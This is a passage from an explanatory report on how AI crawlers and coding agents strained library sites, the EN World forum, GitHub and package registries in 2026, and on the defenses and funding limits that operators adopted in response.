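Hoetzlein also used Logrip's blocklists on two live servers, and both immediately responded faster. This is better evidence of reduced load than the 94 percent figure, though a server also speeds up when a filter blocks human visitors. The label "AI crawlers" is inferred from worldwide interest in data about one part of New York State, which would be consistent with any kind of crawler.

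### EN World

EN World is a 26-year-old news site and forum about tabletop role-playing games. *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026) reported a statement about massive slowdowns by the site's owner, Russ Morrissey, on September 22. Morrissey later described one of them in *EN World remains calm amidst a plague of AI bot swarms* (Codega, 2026). At about 9 a.m. in Britain, he found 18 people and 90,000 bots on the site, instead of the couple of hundred registered users and few thousand guests he would have expected. Later waves reached 150,000 and then nearly 200,000 bots. The site shut down on October 5, reopened by the next morning, and admitted only logged-in readers for part of October 8.

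EN World runs on its own server in a data center, so it can't simply add machines for a few hours. Morrissey said the main limits were database connections and processing power, and that bandwidth was less of a concern. The main harm was that readers couldn't use the site. The bots hadn't raised his server fees, although Girdwood had written that such surges cause immediate financial damage through hosting charges.

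Forum software often counts recent sessions, so one crawler that keeps changing its address can appear as thousands of visitors. The figure of 90,000 therefore doesn't give the number of separate crawlers or the rate of requests. The count of 18 people was low partly because of the outage, since few readers stay on a site that won't load. Users in EN World's *Site connection issues*, an undated forum thread, traced some traffic to the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but anybody can rent a machine there, so this doesn't establish a link to AI.

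### Blocking addresses

A site can block bots by searching its log for addresses that send too many requests and telling its firewall to refuse them. UNC automated this with fail2ban, a program that watches the log and adds the blocks. It gave repeat offenders longer bans, from one day up to a year. Blocking by address can work while a crawler uses a few machines in a data center, because the site's operator can block the whole range if the crawler moves to a neighboring address.

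Crawlers can get around blocks on their IP addresses by using residential proxies. A company that sells this service gets its software onto home computers and phones, sometimes by paying the owners and sometimes by hiding it in an app or browser extension. The crawler sends its request to the company, which passes it to one of these devices, and the device asks the library for the page. The library sees only the home's IP address, and the next request may come through a home in another city. Grant Slater, a developer at the online map OpenStreetMap, reported scrapers arriving through home addresses, according to Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026).

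On December 4, the 22,861 addresses in UNC's figures sent an average of 28 requests each, no more than a student might send in an afternoon. Blocking whole ranges would have done far more harm than good. If each address lay in a different block of 256, the library would have had to block almost 5.9 million addresses to stop them.

Rate limits helped UNC only briefly. It blocked clients that made more than 80 requests in five minutes, and later lowered the limit to 60, but slower clients soon replaced the blocked ones. A thousand clients that each send ten requests a minute would stay under both limits while together sending about 167 requests a second.

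Blocking by User-Agent fails when a bot sends a false one. The autumn crawlers at UNC identified themselves as Microsoft's Edge browser on Windows, and the library couldn't block that User-Agent without also blocking readers who use Edge. Weinberg points out that blocking bots that identify themselves accurately also gives their operators a reason to disguise them.

UNC had more success when it looked at what clients requested. People seldom apply more than half a dozen filters to a search, so the library banned addresses whose searches exceeded a limit of 8 to 12 filters. Weekly requests fell by 81 percent, from 3.6 million to 673,000. The number of addresses rose slightly, from 207,351 to 220,110, probably because each new one could still send a search before its ban. After nearly a month, the crawlers adapted by using fewer filters and more addresses.

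The UNC library eventually blocked all traffic from China for a short time. The bot traffic moved almost immediately to Brazil, and when the library blocked Brazil, it moved to other parts of South America and to Europe. The blocks also shut out readers in those countries.

### Proof-of-work challenges

A proof-of-work challenge makes the visitor's computer do a small calculation before it gets a page. Anubis, an open-source program by Xe Iaso, sits in front of the web server and works in four steps:

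1. When a browser requests a page, Anubis sends back a challenge, which is a string of characters, and a piece of JavaScript.
2. The script adds a number to the challenge and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable string of digits. It tries one number after another until the output begins with enough zeros.
3. The browser returns the successful number, and Anubis checks it with a single calculation.
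4. Anubis gives the browser a cookie that admits it for a while without a new challenge.

The output uses digits with 16 possible values, so each has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero. The average number of tries for *d* zeros is therefore:

**Average tries = 16ᵈ**

Ryabitsev, an administrator of kernel.org, which publishes the Linux source code, set the difficulty at 4 zeros. That takes an average of 65,536 tries, and a fifth zero would raise the average to about a million.

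A computer that makes a million tries a second solves the easier challenge in about 0.07 seconds. A crawler that solved a new challenge for each of a million pages would need 18 hours on the same computer. That much computing time is trivial for a large company, so the computation required can't be the main reason Anubis works.

Anubis's JavaScript challenge seems to work because many crawlers, like those Wikimedia noticed, don't run JavaScript. The owner of a small server reports in *Self Hosting Self Defense* that bots kept reloading the challenge without trying to solve it. Anubis could send that page from memory, which slightly reduced the server's load. This protection may not last. One participant in the mailing-list thread *More attacks by dump AI-bots* had some success with Anubis but expected crawlers to start solving the challenges once enough sites used them.

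Duke's library began using Anubis, a program that tests visitors' browsers to keep out bots, in June 2025, and its websites became much faster. The library warns that readers are more likely to be blocked by mistake if they are off the university's network, use an old browser, or have switched off JavaScript or cookies. Blocked readers can fill in a contact form, and staff usually reply within five business days. In *Anubis*, Ormandy sympathizes with the aim but complains that the program blocked access to kernel.org. Simple programs that collect records for a scholarly index don't run JavaScript, so they also fail the test unless the site makes an exception.

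### Commercial filters

A commercial filter checks each request before it reaches the site. It rates the request on signals such as the IP address's history, browser details and the pattern of visits, then admits it, blocks it or makes the visitor pass a test. The filter company may recognize an address that is new to a library because it has seen that address on other sites.

UNC bought such a filter in early 2025. After nearly a month of calm, large numbers of bots began to get through. An additional detection system seemed to stop them in a trial, but it would have more than doubled the price. The library then tried Turnstile, a free Cloudflare test that runs in the browser and usually requires no action from the reader. The library used the test only for searches with filters, at most once a day for each client, and exempted people on campus. The server's load returned to normal within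 hours. The few outages that followed ended when the library restored its own limit on search filters.

Testing visitors only on pages that put a heavy load on the server also left individual catalog records open to search engines and other programs. A small site that can choose which pages to protect should probably start with the heavy ones, because that gives most of the reduction in load while blocking fewer welcome visitors.

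According to EDCH's *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the Directory of Open Access Books uses Cloudflare for bot protection and has nearly eliminated its "service unavailable" errors, while the OAPEN Library, a related service for open-access books, uses Anubis.

Some of Weinberg's respondents worried that they would depend on Cloudflare permanently and had no independent way to check how well it worked. Another respondent, whose collection ran on Amazon's cloud, was paying Amazon for protection from bots that also ran there. One company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10 percent to cover the cost of the extra traffic.

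### Welcome visitors who get blocked

One collection's Cloudflare filter misidentified a school as a bot, and the collection could not exempt an individual address. Library users can have the same trouble when they read journals through their library's proxy server. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen's interview with Weinberg commented that many of these servers run on the same Amazon cloud as the bots.

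UNC received one complaint about its filter limit in five months and had two incidents with Turnstile in four months. These low numbers are encouraging but incomplete, because someone who sees an error page may leave without reporting it. The respondent who mentioned the school's complaint believed that most mistaken blocks were never discovered.

Repositories need to let some bots in, because people usually find their papers through search engines or aggregators such as CORE, which gather records from many repositories into one index. If a filter blocks an aggregator's bot, new papers stop appearing in the index, and the repository may not notice because its own site still works. Shearer and Walk, quoted by Amell, found that the defenses were impeding both people and benign systems. COAR had already warned that blocks were affecting aggregators, indexing services and directories.

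Blocking bots can also keep archives from saving web pages. Amell cites the writer Eric Hellman, who reported that Cloudflare's filter kept the Internet Archive from saving MIT Press's pages. Some sites restrict the Archive for reasons other than overload. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access, according to Nieman Lab reporting summarized by Techdirt. Major publishers that had done so earlier feared that AI companies would take their articles from the Archive's copies to use as training data.

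Requiring a login is stricter than any of these filters. Morrissey called it "better than nothing" at EN World but expected bots to get past it eventually. Most of Weinberg's respondents were reluctant to try it because they had put their collections online for anyone to use, and a login would also keep out search engines and archives.

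## GitHub's 2026 outages and the growth of coding agents

Unlike crawlers, which mostly read pages, often without the site owner's permission, coding agents also write, usually through the account of a customer who wants them to. Many of them work on GitHub, a Microsoft service where programmers store code and review each other's changes. It has 225 million users, according to ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained*. During 2026, GitHub had repeated outages while agents' use of it grew quickly. GitHub could hardly block the agents, since customers had asked for them and it sells one itself as part of Copilot, its AI coding service.

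### What one pull request sets in motion

GitHub runs on Git, a program that records the versions of a project's files. The files and their history form a repository. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, sends commits to GitHub in a push, and opens a pull request to propose adding them to the project's main version. If the project's members accept the proposal, they merge it.

When an agent fixes how a shop's website displays dates, GitHub checks that the agent's account has permission to change the code and saves the change to Git storage. When the agent opens a pull request, GitHub checks whether the change conflicts with other people's work and whether the project's branch protection rules allow a merge. GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, starts the project's tests. Other systems notify reviewers, update the search index and send webhooks, which are messages to outside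 programs about the change. Background jobs, databases, caches and APIs support these steps. GitHub (2026) listed these twelve systems in an April update on its availability and said that one slow system could affect several products.

Relying on twelve systems is risky even if each one is dependable. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If a pull request needs all twelve and they fail independently, pull requests fully work only 0.999¹² of the time, or 98.8 percent, which leaves about 8.6 hours a month when they don't. In practice, a pull request can work without some of the systems, such as notifications, and systems often fail at the same time.

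Caches answer most requests at Wikimedia, but they can't handle pushes, because every push contains something new. GitHub also has to store each push several times. GitHub's *Introducing DGit* (2016) describes a design that keeps three copies of each repository and accepts a write only after at least two copies have confirmed it. Because a read needs only one copy, extra copies let more people read a repository at once, but they add work to every push.

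### Growth in commits and capacity

In October 2025, GitHub began a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded that it needed to design for thirty times its size at that point. Vlad Fedorov, its chief technology officer, wrote that the main reason was that work by agents had accelerated sharply since the second half of December.

Fedorov's April update and GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) include charts of monthly activity:

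| Per month | April 2026 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 107% |
| Merged pull requests | 90 million | 130 million | 44% |
| New repositories | 20 million | 24 million | 20% |

Commits per merged pull request rose from about 16 to about 22. In a summary of GitHub's engineering work in *Developer Weekly Briefing*, Smith (2026) writes that a developer pushes a few times a day, while an agent might go through dozens of rounds of commits in that time, often in several repositories at once. The rise fits that description, but the ratio would also rise if people rejected more pull requests, since GitHub counts commits whether or not the pull request is merged.

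At the pace of those four months, commits would double every 3.8 months, growing tenfold in about 13 months and thirtyfold in about 19. Four months is a short period to base a forecast on, but this growth rate shows why a plan for tenfold growth could look too small soon after it began.

Later figures are much higher, but they don't belong to the same series. Smith gives 7.38 billion commits for September, five times as many as a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports sixfold growth to 7.4 billion. Commits are unlikely to have risen from 2.9 billion to 7.4 billion in a month. Fivefold growth also implies about 1.5 billion commits in September 2025 alone, whereas GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (2025) counted 986 million for the whole year. GitHub evidently counted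 different things at different times, so growth rates are meaningful only within one series.

By August, GitHub had added more than 3 million processor cores and 120 petabytes of fast storage. It filled its own data centers until they ran short of power, and moved much of the remaining work to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure's share of the load rose from 12 percent in May to about 58 percent in August. GitHub (2026) said in its June report that it had stopped moving more traffic to Azure for about a month after an incident on May 21.

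### The outage of August 17

On August 17, traffic reached a new peak at GitHub's data center in the central United States. Errors began at 13:28 UTC. In its incident report, GitHub (2026) traced the first failure to a sidecar, a helper program that runs beside a service and handles its network traffic. GitHub's systems should have started more copies as demand rose, but the scaling rule was based on the main service and did not account for the sidecar's limit on simultaneous requests.

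A limit on simultaneous requests allows fewer requests per second as replies slow down. A sidecar that can hold 100 requests at once can pass on 1,000 a second if each takes 0.1 seconds, but only 200 a second if each takes 0.5 seconds. The main service may not look busy, because requests waiting for a reply use little processor time.

The failure spread until four load balancers, machines that distribute requests among servers, could not handle any more network connections. Requests to check users' identities passed through these machines. Since most GitHub services need that check, a network problem in one data center disrupted issues, pull requests, Actions and Copilot. At the peak, about 20 percent of web and API requests failed, as did about half of downloads of code archives and raw files. GitHub's own systems made the outage worse by retrying failed requests too readily.

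Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia, where servers handled it. When they paused the load-balancing software on the four overloaded machines at the same time, most services recovered immediately.

The Copilot Token Service, which gives programs the credentials they need to use Copilot, took hours longer to recover. Slow replies from one internal address had exposed an old bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. After one failed request for a credential, the editor could send many more and enter a loop. Traffic to the service rose from the usual 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. GitHub reduced retries in its gateways, the systems that receive requests from outside. It also refused credential requests with the error code 403, "forbidden", then accepted them again one site at a time.

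| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:28 | Errors begin |
| 13:40 | GitHub posts the first public notice |
| 16:36 | Most services have recovered |
| 18:03 | Actions recovers |
| 19:13 | GitHub reports improvement after partly disabling credential retries |
| 21:02 | The Copilot Token Service recovers |
| 21:15 | GitHub closes the incident |

The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes, measured from the first errors. GitHub's availability report for August 2026 gives 7 hours and 35 minutes because that figure starts at the first public notice.

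GitHub also said that "scraping attacks" on the addresses that serve code archives had hindered recovery. It didn't identify the senders or explain why it considered the traffic an attack. StatusCake, which sells website monitoring, points out in *What Broke GitHub on August 17 and How Retries Made the Incident* (2026) that such traffic has the same effect on an overloaded system whatever the sender's intent.

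Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused the outage, while the incident report attributes it to a misconfigured scaling policy. Both can be true if the policy had been misconfigured for some time before that day. He also called the outage a capacity failure at its core. That description fits the first hours, but the retry loop seems to account for most of the last three hours.

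### How retries multiply

Retrying a failed request makes sense when the failure is brief or affects only one server, but when the whole system is overloaded, each retry adds to the load that caused the failure.

The effect multiplies when several layers of software retry independently. Suppose an editor asks a gateway for something, the gateway asks a service, and the service asks a database. Each of the three senders tries up to three times before it reports a failure. If the database is down, the service sends it three requests for every one that comes from the gateway. The gateway makes three attempts of its own, which brings the total to 9, and the editor's three attempts bring it to 27. With *k* layers that each try up to *n* times:

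**Maximum requests = nᵏ**

A fourth layer would raise the total from 27 tries to 81. Copilot's credential traffic rose tenfold, close to the ninefold increase that two layers with three tries each could produce. But GitHub described a loop, which may have no fixed number of tries.

The formula gives the worst case. If each attempt fails with probability *p*, a layer that tries up to three times makes 1 + *p* + *p*² attempts on average. The average is 1.24 when 20 percent of attempts fail and 3 when all of them fail. Retries therefore add much more load during an outage than on a normal day, when few attempts fail.

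Retries can also keep a system down after the original fault is gone. Suppose a service can complete 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. A short interruption leaves a long queue, and clients begin to time out before their replies arrive. If each client then sends its request three times, the service receives 2,400 requests a second and the queue keeps growing, although the service could handle the original 800. Engineers call this a retry storm. Stopping it usually requires someone to cut off traffic so that the queue can empty, which is probably why pausing the four load balancers worked so quickly.

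Back-off, in which a client waits longer before each new attempt, gives a system time to recover from a short fault. But in a long outage, new requests keep arriving and clients eventually make every allowed attempt for each one, so the service in the example would still receive about 2,400 requests a second, though it would take somewhat longer to reach that rate.

Back-off also fails if the client isn't programmed to treat the reply as a reason to wait. On May 5, GitHub hit an internal rate limit while starting more virtual machines for Actions. Its software had back-off for such cases, but the response code didn't trigger it, according to GitHub's availability report for May 2026. About 13.5 percent of jobs that requested a standard machine failed. During an Actions outage on August 6, machines kept retrying jobs that GitHub had already revoked, which delayed valid work. These retries,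 like those in VS Code, came from ordinary programming errors rather than an AI model's decisions.

### Retry budgets

After the August outages, GitHub introduced consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts for requests between its own services. A retry limit caps the attempts for a single request, while a retry budget caps retries as a share of all the requests a program sends.

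One common way to enforce a 10 percent retry budget is to give the program a tenth of a credit for each new request and deduct one credit for each retry. When it has no credit left, it reports the failure without retrying. If the program sends 1,000 new requests a second and 50 fail, it can retry them all. If all 1,000 fail, it can send only 100 retries a second, while a limit of three tries per request would allow 2,000.

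If every layer has a budget *b*, written as a fraction, the worst case over a longer period becomes:

**Maximum load = (1 + b)ᵏ × original load**

Three layers that each have a retry budget of 10 percent can raise the load by a third, while the earlier rule could multiply it by 27. In the retry storm above, the service would receive 880 requests a second instead of 2,400. That is below its capacity of 1,000, so the queue would shrink and the service would recover without help.

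Retry budgets also cause some requests to fail during an outage when a second attempt would have succeeded. GitHub hasn't said how large its budgets are, so outsiders can't work out how much protection they give. The variable timeouts are probably meant to keep requests that failed together from all being retried at once.

GitHub's budgets also apply only between its own services, so they can't limit requests from an editor or agent on a customer's computer, where the Copilot loop began. GitHub said it would fix VS Code separately. It can refuse excess requests from other companies' software, but it has to rely on those companies to stop their software from sending them.

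### How much of the trouble came from AI

GitHub has an interest in blaming its outages on growth in AI, because that explanation makes them look less like neglect and advertises demand for a product it sells. Still, its figures support the claim that agents caused much of the growth in activity on the site. More than 40 percent of September's pull requests began with an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). September had 110 million such pull requests, about six times as many as March.

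Those numbers imply that total pull requests rose from about 108 million in March to at most 275 million in September. Agents would then account for at least 55 percent of the increase. The true share is probably higher, because people also open pull requests containing AI-written code. However, people's own pull requests also seem to have grown, perhaps from 90 million to as many as 165 million, so GitHub might have needed more capacity even without agents' pull requests.

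The link between growth and particular outages is less consistent. On April 23, a software defect corrupted merges in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved pull requests in order. When the queue squash-merged two or more pull requests as a group, later merges undid earlier changes. The defect affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. All the commits remained in Git, but GitHub couldn't repair every repository automatically. More traffic doesn't cause an error like this, although the rush to rebuild may make errors more likely. Fedorov acknowledged in August that GitHub's operational practices hadn't kept up with the pace of change.

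On April 27, an overloaded search system stopped returning results, and pull requests and issues seemed to vanish from the website. GitHub suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, but had not finished its analysis when it published its account. If a botnet was responsible, the outage was an attack, not an accident caused by agents. However, scrapers that use residential proxies can look much like a botnet, as the libraries found. The source of an earlier slowdown is also uncertain. GitHub (2026) reported that on December 22, 2025, a severe spike in traffic, mostly to search addresses, slowed the site for visitors who weren't logged in. Coding agents normally log in, so a crawler seems more likely to have caused it.

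In May, load contributed directly to two of nine incidents: a database change on May 4 that used up connections as traffic neared its weekly peak, and the failed attempt to add machines on May 5. Several others followed mistakes in configuration or maintenance. In one, an automated review suspended the account that Actions needed to run. In another, a database table ran out of 32-bit IDs, which are limited to about 4.3 billion. Growth may have made the table run out sooner, but it would have run out eventually anyway.

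August fits GitHub's explanation better. Three of the month's five incidents were capacity failures, and they made up almost two thirds of the total incident hours. On August 6, services for Actions were running so close to their limits that a routine software update caused an outage of more than ten hours by briefly taking some copies of them out of use. On August 26, a burst of events overloaded a database during the daily peak, and GitHub had no automatic mechanism to slow incoming work. The other two incidents began at outside suppliers, one providing a cloud database and the other AI models.

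Outside analysts doubted that growth was a sufficient excuse. After the April incidents, Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that GitHub's load had grown about 3.5-fold over two years, growth that many services could handle by adding machines. A third-party tracker put GitHub's uptime at 85.51 percent over 90 days, which means that some part of the site, though rarely all of it, was down for an average of about three and a half hours a day. Gergely noted that GitHub's direct competitors, GitLab and Bitbucket, had fewer problems.

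Gergely blamed late planning more than the load itself. Google was already preparing for ten times as much code in July 2025, three months before GitHub started on its plan for tenfold growth. GitHub was also short of space in its own data centers and began moving to Azure just before the load surged. Many of GitHub's systems were more than ten years old, and a service that stores so much changing data is hard to spread over more machines.

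Gergely presumed that the load on GitHub's rivals had risen similarly but gave no figures, which weakens the comparison. If agents' makers and users favor GitHub, its competitors' load may have grown much less. The point about 3.5-fold growth also became weaker over the summer, because growth of that size over two years averages about 5 percent a month, while commits grew by about 20 percent a month between April and August.

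Both late planning and fast growth seem necessary to explain the August failures. Fedorov largely accepted this, writing that growth explained the pressure on GitHub's systems but "does not excuse these outages".

### Incidents and rebuilding since September

The number of incidents hasn't followed the growth in traffic. In its monthly reports, starting with ten incidents in April, GitHub (2026) counted:

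| Month in 2026 | Incidents |
|---|---|
| April | 10 |
| May | 9 |
| June | 6 |
| July | 8 |
| August | 5 |
| September | 2 |
| October | 8 |

September had the fewest incidents, according to Oleksy's *GitHub availability report* (2026), although activity was at a record level. Oleksy counted eight in October, which makes it hard to call September a turning point. These counts also don't reflect severity. August had only five incidents, but two were among the year's worst. Not all the incidents concern GitHub's own capacity. Pingoru's *GitHub Outage History* lists a 75-minute Copilot disruption on October 28 that came from external model providers.

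GitHub has kept adding hardware, and Tom's Hardware put the year's additions at 4 million processor cores and 160 petabytes of storage by late October. But more machines don't help much when many agents push to the same repository. Smith explains that Git has long relied on a single writer for each repository, so pushes have to take turns. If each write takes a tenth of a second, a repository can accept only ten pushes a second, while a thousand agents that each push once a minute would send almost 17 a second.

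*Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026) describes a replacement storage system designed to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once. Smith reports that the new system handled up to 35 times as many writes in GitHub's internal tests, but those tests may not match the mix of work on the live site.

GitHub has also copied all but one in ten million of its repositories to Azure, according to *The bridge to agent-scale Git infrastructure* (White and Dye, 2026). For the rest, it plans to use "per-reference quorums". A reference is a name, such as a branch name, that points to a commit, so the copies of a repository would presumably agree on each branch separately instead of on the whole repository at once. Faster storage should relieve the busiest projects, but it wouldn't have prevented the August 17 outage, which began in the network before requests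 reached the stored code.

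## Package registries: machine downloads and who pays for them

When an agent's push to GitHub starts a project's tests, the machine that runs them usually has to download other people's code first. That code comes in packages, which are ready-made pieces of software for tasks such as handling dates, drawing charts or encrypting passwords. A package registry stores packages and lets anyone download them for free. Most programming languages have one, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, Maven Central for Java and NuGet for Microsoft's .NET. Open VSX is a registry for extensions to code editors.

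### Why one build downloads hundreds of packages

A build turns source code into a program that can run. Suppose a shop's website uses 20 packages, and those depend on others, which depend on still others, for a total of 300. On a programmer's laptop, the build tool downloads the 300 once and keeps the copies. Automated tests often run on a temporary machine that starts with no copies and is deleted when the tests end, so the next run downloads everything again. Fifty runs a day make 15,000 downloads, even if none of the packages has changed.

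A company can avoid nearly all of these downloads by running a cache for its own machines. The registry then sends each package once, and the cache supplies every later run. Sonatype, the software company that runs Maven Central, points out in *Beyond IPs* that components there never change after publication, so a stored copy can't go out of date. Yet Sonatype found organizations downloading the same components more than half a million times a month, or about once every five seconds, and doing so with thousands of components.

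Because packages don't change, registries can also use delivery networks to send stored copies. Heavy downloading is therefore less likely to stop a registry than heavy use of filtered searches is to stop a library catalog. The harm is mainly higher bills for bandwidth and storage, and more work for the small teams that run the registries.

### Trillions of downloads, mostly from a few addresses

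Sonatype's *When OSS Growth Meets Gravity* puts downloads from four registries in 2025 at 9.8 trillion, an average of about 310,000 a second.

| Registry | Downloads in 2025 | Growth over 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| npm | 7.97 trillion | 65% |
| Maven Central | 839 billion | 19% |
| PyPI | 805 billion | 51% |
| NuGet | 223 billion | 17% |

The total mostly reflects JavaScript, since npm accounts for 81 percent of it. Sonatype can count Maven Central's downloads from its own logs, but other organizations run the other three registries, so those figures presumably come from their operators. Sonatype also seems to have changed what it counts. Its earlier post, *Maven Central and the Tragedy of the Commons*, reported more than 1 trillion downloads from Maven Central in a single year, which is more than the 2025 figure even though downloads supposedly kept growing.

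The same post reported that 1 percent of IP addresses used 83 percent of Maven Central's bandwidth. Brian Fox, Sonatype's chief technology officer, later said that less than 1 percent of addresses accounted for 82 percent of "consumption", according to Glasswings' *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026). By that figure, the average address in this group uses at least 450 times as much as the average address outside it. The small difference between the two percentages doesn't indicate a trend, because the first measures data sent and the second may measure requests.

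Addresses also don't reliably identify users, because a company may send all its builds through one address or spread them over thousands. Users are even harder to identify when they download through cloud providers. In Sonatype's more recent data, the three largest providers had 32.5 percent of the addresses but more than 86 percent of the downloads, about 13 times as many per address as everybody else.

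Sonatype has a commercial reason to emphasize repeated downloads, because it sells a caching program, Nexus Repository, and recommended it in the posts that reported the heavy use. But its advice to use a cache is sound, since a cache from any other supplier would reduce the load just as well.

### Agents and older causes

Much of the waste is older than coding agents. In September 2025, eight organizations that run or support registries published an open letter, *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). It blamed automated builds, large-scale security scanners and temporary containers for "enormous strain", then added that AI was driving a further increase. Scanners download a program's packages to check them for known flaws, often starting from an empty cache each time.

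A year later, the governing board of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gave AI a much larger role, writing in *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) that downloads were growing by 30 to 50 percent a year, "mostly driven by the explosion of agentic coding agents". It offered no data for that claim. Fox had said on the podcast Open Source Security (2025) that Maven Central's growth curve had the same shape every year, only bigger, which suggests that agents added to growth that had already begun.

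Registries can't easily measure the agents' share of traffic. An agent that builds a Java program will normally run Maven or Gradle, the two build tools that produce 81.1 percent of Maven Central's traffic. The log then shows the tool and perhaps a cloud provider's address, just as it would for a scheduled build that didn't involve AI.

Growth by registry doesn't show how much AI agents contribute either. Sonatype connects PyPI's 51 percent growth to AI and cloud development, but people who build AI systems rely heavily on Python packages, so the growth could come from their work as well as from software written by AI. Maven Central grew more slowly, which Sonatype attributes partly to limits it had placed on the registry's heaviest users.

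Publishing figures fit the spread of coding agents better. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) reports that PyPI gained 130,000 new packages in 2025 and was adding nearly 900 a day in 2026. At that pace it would add about 330,000 in a year, roughly 150 percent more than in 2025. However, Sonatype counts 215,000 new packages for 2025, which would put the increase closer to 50 percent. Spammers and attackers also publish packages automatically, so even an accurate count wouldn't isolate the work of coding agents.

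### From an open letter to limits

Sonatype had begun by slowing downloads from individual IP addresses. When it found organizations spreading their downloads over hundreds or thousands of addresses, it added thresholds for whole organizations. The September 2025 letter brought separate registries into a joint campaign. Its signatories included the operators of PyPI, Maven Central, Open VSX, the Rust registry crates.io and the PHP registry Packagist. They called the situation "not (yet) a crisis" and proposed that large users help fund the infrastructure, pay for high-volume access or buy extras such as usage statistics.

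Open VSX then replaced its single set of limits with tiers for different kinds of users. Its connection to AI is unusually direct because it supplies extensions to AI code editors such as Cursor and Google's Antigravity. The Eclipse Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Open VSX, estimated in *Scaling the Open VSX Registry responsibly with rate limiting* that one developer directing dozens of agents can create the load of twenty or more traditional users. It did not explain how it made the estimate, which describes what can happen rather than what the average developer does. If one developer in twenty created twenty times the usual load and the others changed nothing, the total load would nearly double.

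The Eclipse Foundation planned to monitor traffic before adjusting any limits. Its work plan included an hourly cap for each anonymous address, a higher cap for logged-in users, and separate quotas for each tier.

Paid service followed on April 21, 2026. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) named Amazon's cloud division, Google and Cursor as the first customers. They are promised 99.95 percent uptime, which allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, while individual developers and open-source projects never pay. Open VSX was then serving more than 300 million downloads a month. The figure later passed 600 million, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX 1.0.0*, though either more agents or more people using these editors would raise it.

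On May 6, registry operators announced a working group at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, to work out funding, security and rules together. In a second open letter published that day, they wrote that registries needed commercial users as paying customers.

### Maven Central's limits on publishers

Maven Central next moved to limit uploads. Sonatype's *Open Publishing, Commercial Scale* announced that heavy publishers would see warnings from June 16, 2026 and face enforced limits from August 11. It argued mainly that companies were using a free public registry to deliver software to their own customers.

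Publishing is concentrated too, though less than downloading. Sonatype's *Maven Central Publishing Limits* reports that 10 percent of namespaces, the names under which publishers release packages, accounted for more than 88 percent of files published over 90 days. Sonatype set its monthly limits at the threshold for the top tenth of publishers, which in its published data is 1,167 files, 78 megabytes or 7 releases. Under the current rules, a publisher that exceeds a limit has 30 days to respond. After that, Maven Central rejects new releases that would keep the publisher above the limit, but everything already published stays available.

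Volunteers protested as soon as the warnings appeared. Many of them used Kotlin Multiplatform, which lets developers write one program for phones, browsers and desktop computers but publishes a separate package for each platform. One developer described a library with 15 modules, most of them for 14 platforms, and about 50 files for each combination. A single release therefore contained roughly 10,000 files, about nine times the monthly limit. Many of these files were signatures and checksums, which let users verify a download. Sonatype required some of them, and build tools added others that nobody needed.

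In a chat with the Kotlin developers, Fox said he had meant the limits to trigger a review of unusual publishing, and had never meant to target typical open-source projects. One developer objected that the burden was falling on people who put in "countless hours for free". Fox admitted that he hadn't expected such a large impact. But Sonatype set the limit to affect the top tenth of publishers, so it should have checked in advance how many of them were volunteers.

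On July 16, Sonatype postponed enforcement to October 1. In *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026), the company conceded that file counts and release sizes often reflect how a project is built and are a poor basis for prices. It planned to raise the limits for open-source projects that needed more room and to develop separate prices for companies.

The revised rules are easier on volunteers but harder on some small firms. According to Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026), any package that supports a commercial product requires a paid plan from October 1, no matter how little its owner publishes. A firm with one tiny package can therefore owe a fee when a large community project doesn't.

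Codename One, a small company, had already decided to leave Maven Central. In *Why Codename One Is Moving Beyond Maven Central*, Almog (2026) reported that his company's publishing came to 2.12 gigabytes, against a guideline of 80 megabytes. He accepted that Sonatype could charge for this, but argued that a fee on a small supplier isn't paid by the large enterprises that benefit most from its software. Codename One finished moving new releases to its own repository on August 28, so users of older projects must add that repository to their settings to get updates.

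The company also cut its releases from 229.5 to 76.9 megabytes, mainly by no longer republishing the same third-party libraries every week. The limits had evidently exposed waste, but at about 65 versions a year, the smaller releases would still have averaged about 420 megabytes a month, five times the guideline.

### Why the waste persists

Fox's name for the underlying problem is "cost transfer", in an essay for Sonatype. A company that skips the cache saves its engineers some work, and the registry pays for the extra downloads. Let *C* be the yearly cost of running a cache, *B* what the company itself gains from faster builds and lower network fees, and *R* what the registry saves:

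**The company installs a cache if B > C, but the cache is worthwhile overall if B + R > C**

In an invented example, a cache costs a company $5,000 a year and saves it $4,000, while saving the registry $3,000. The company won't install it, although doing so would save the two together $2,000. If the registry starts refusing excess downloads and the failed builds would cost the company another $2,000 a year, the cache becomes worth buying. A hobbyist's cache would save the registry almost nothing, so there is little reason to demand one, and limits should start with the heaviest users.

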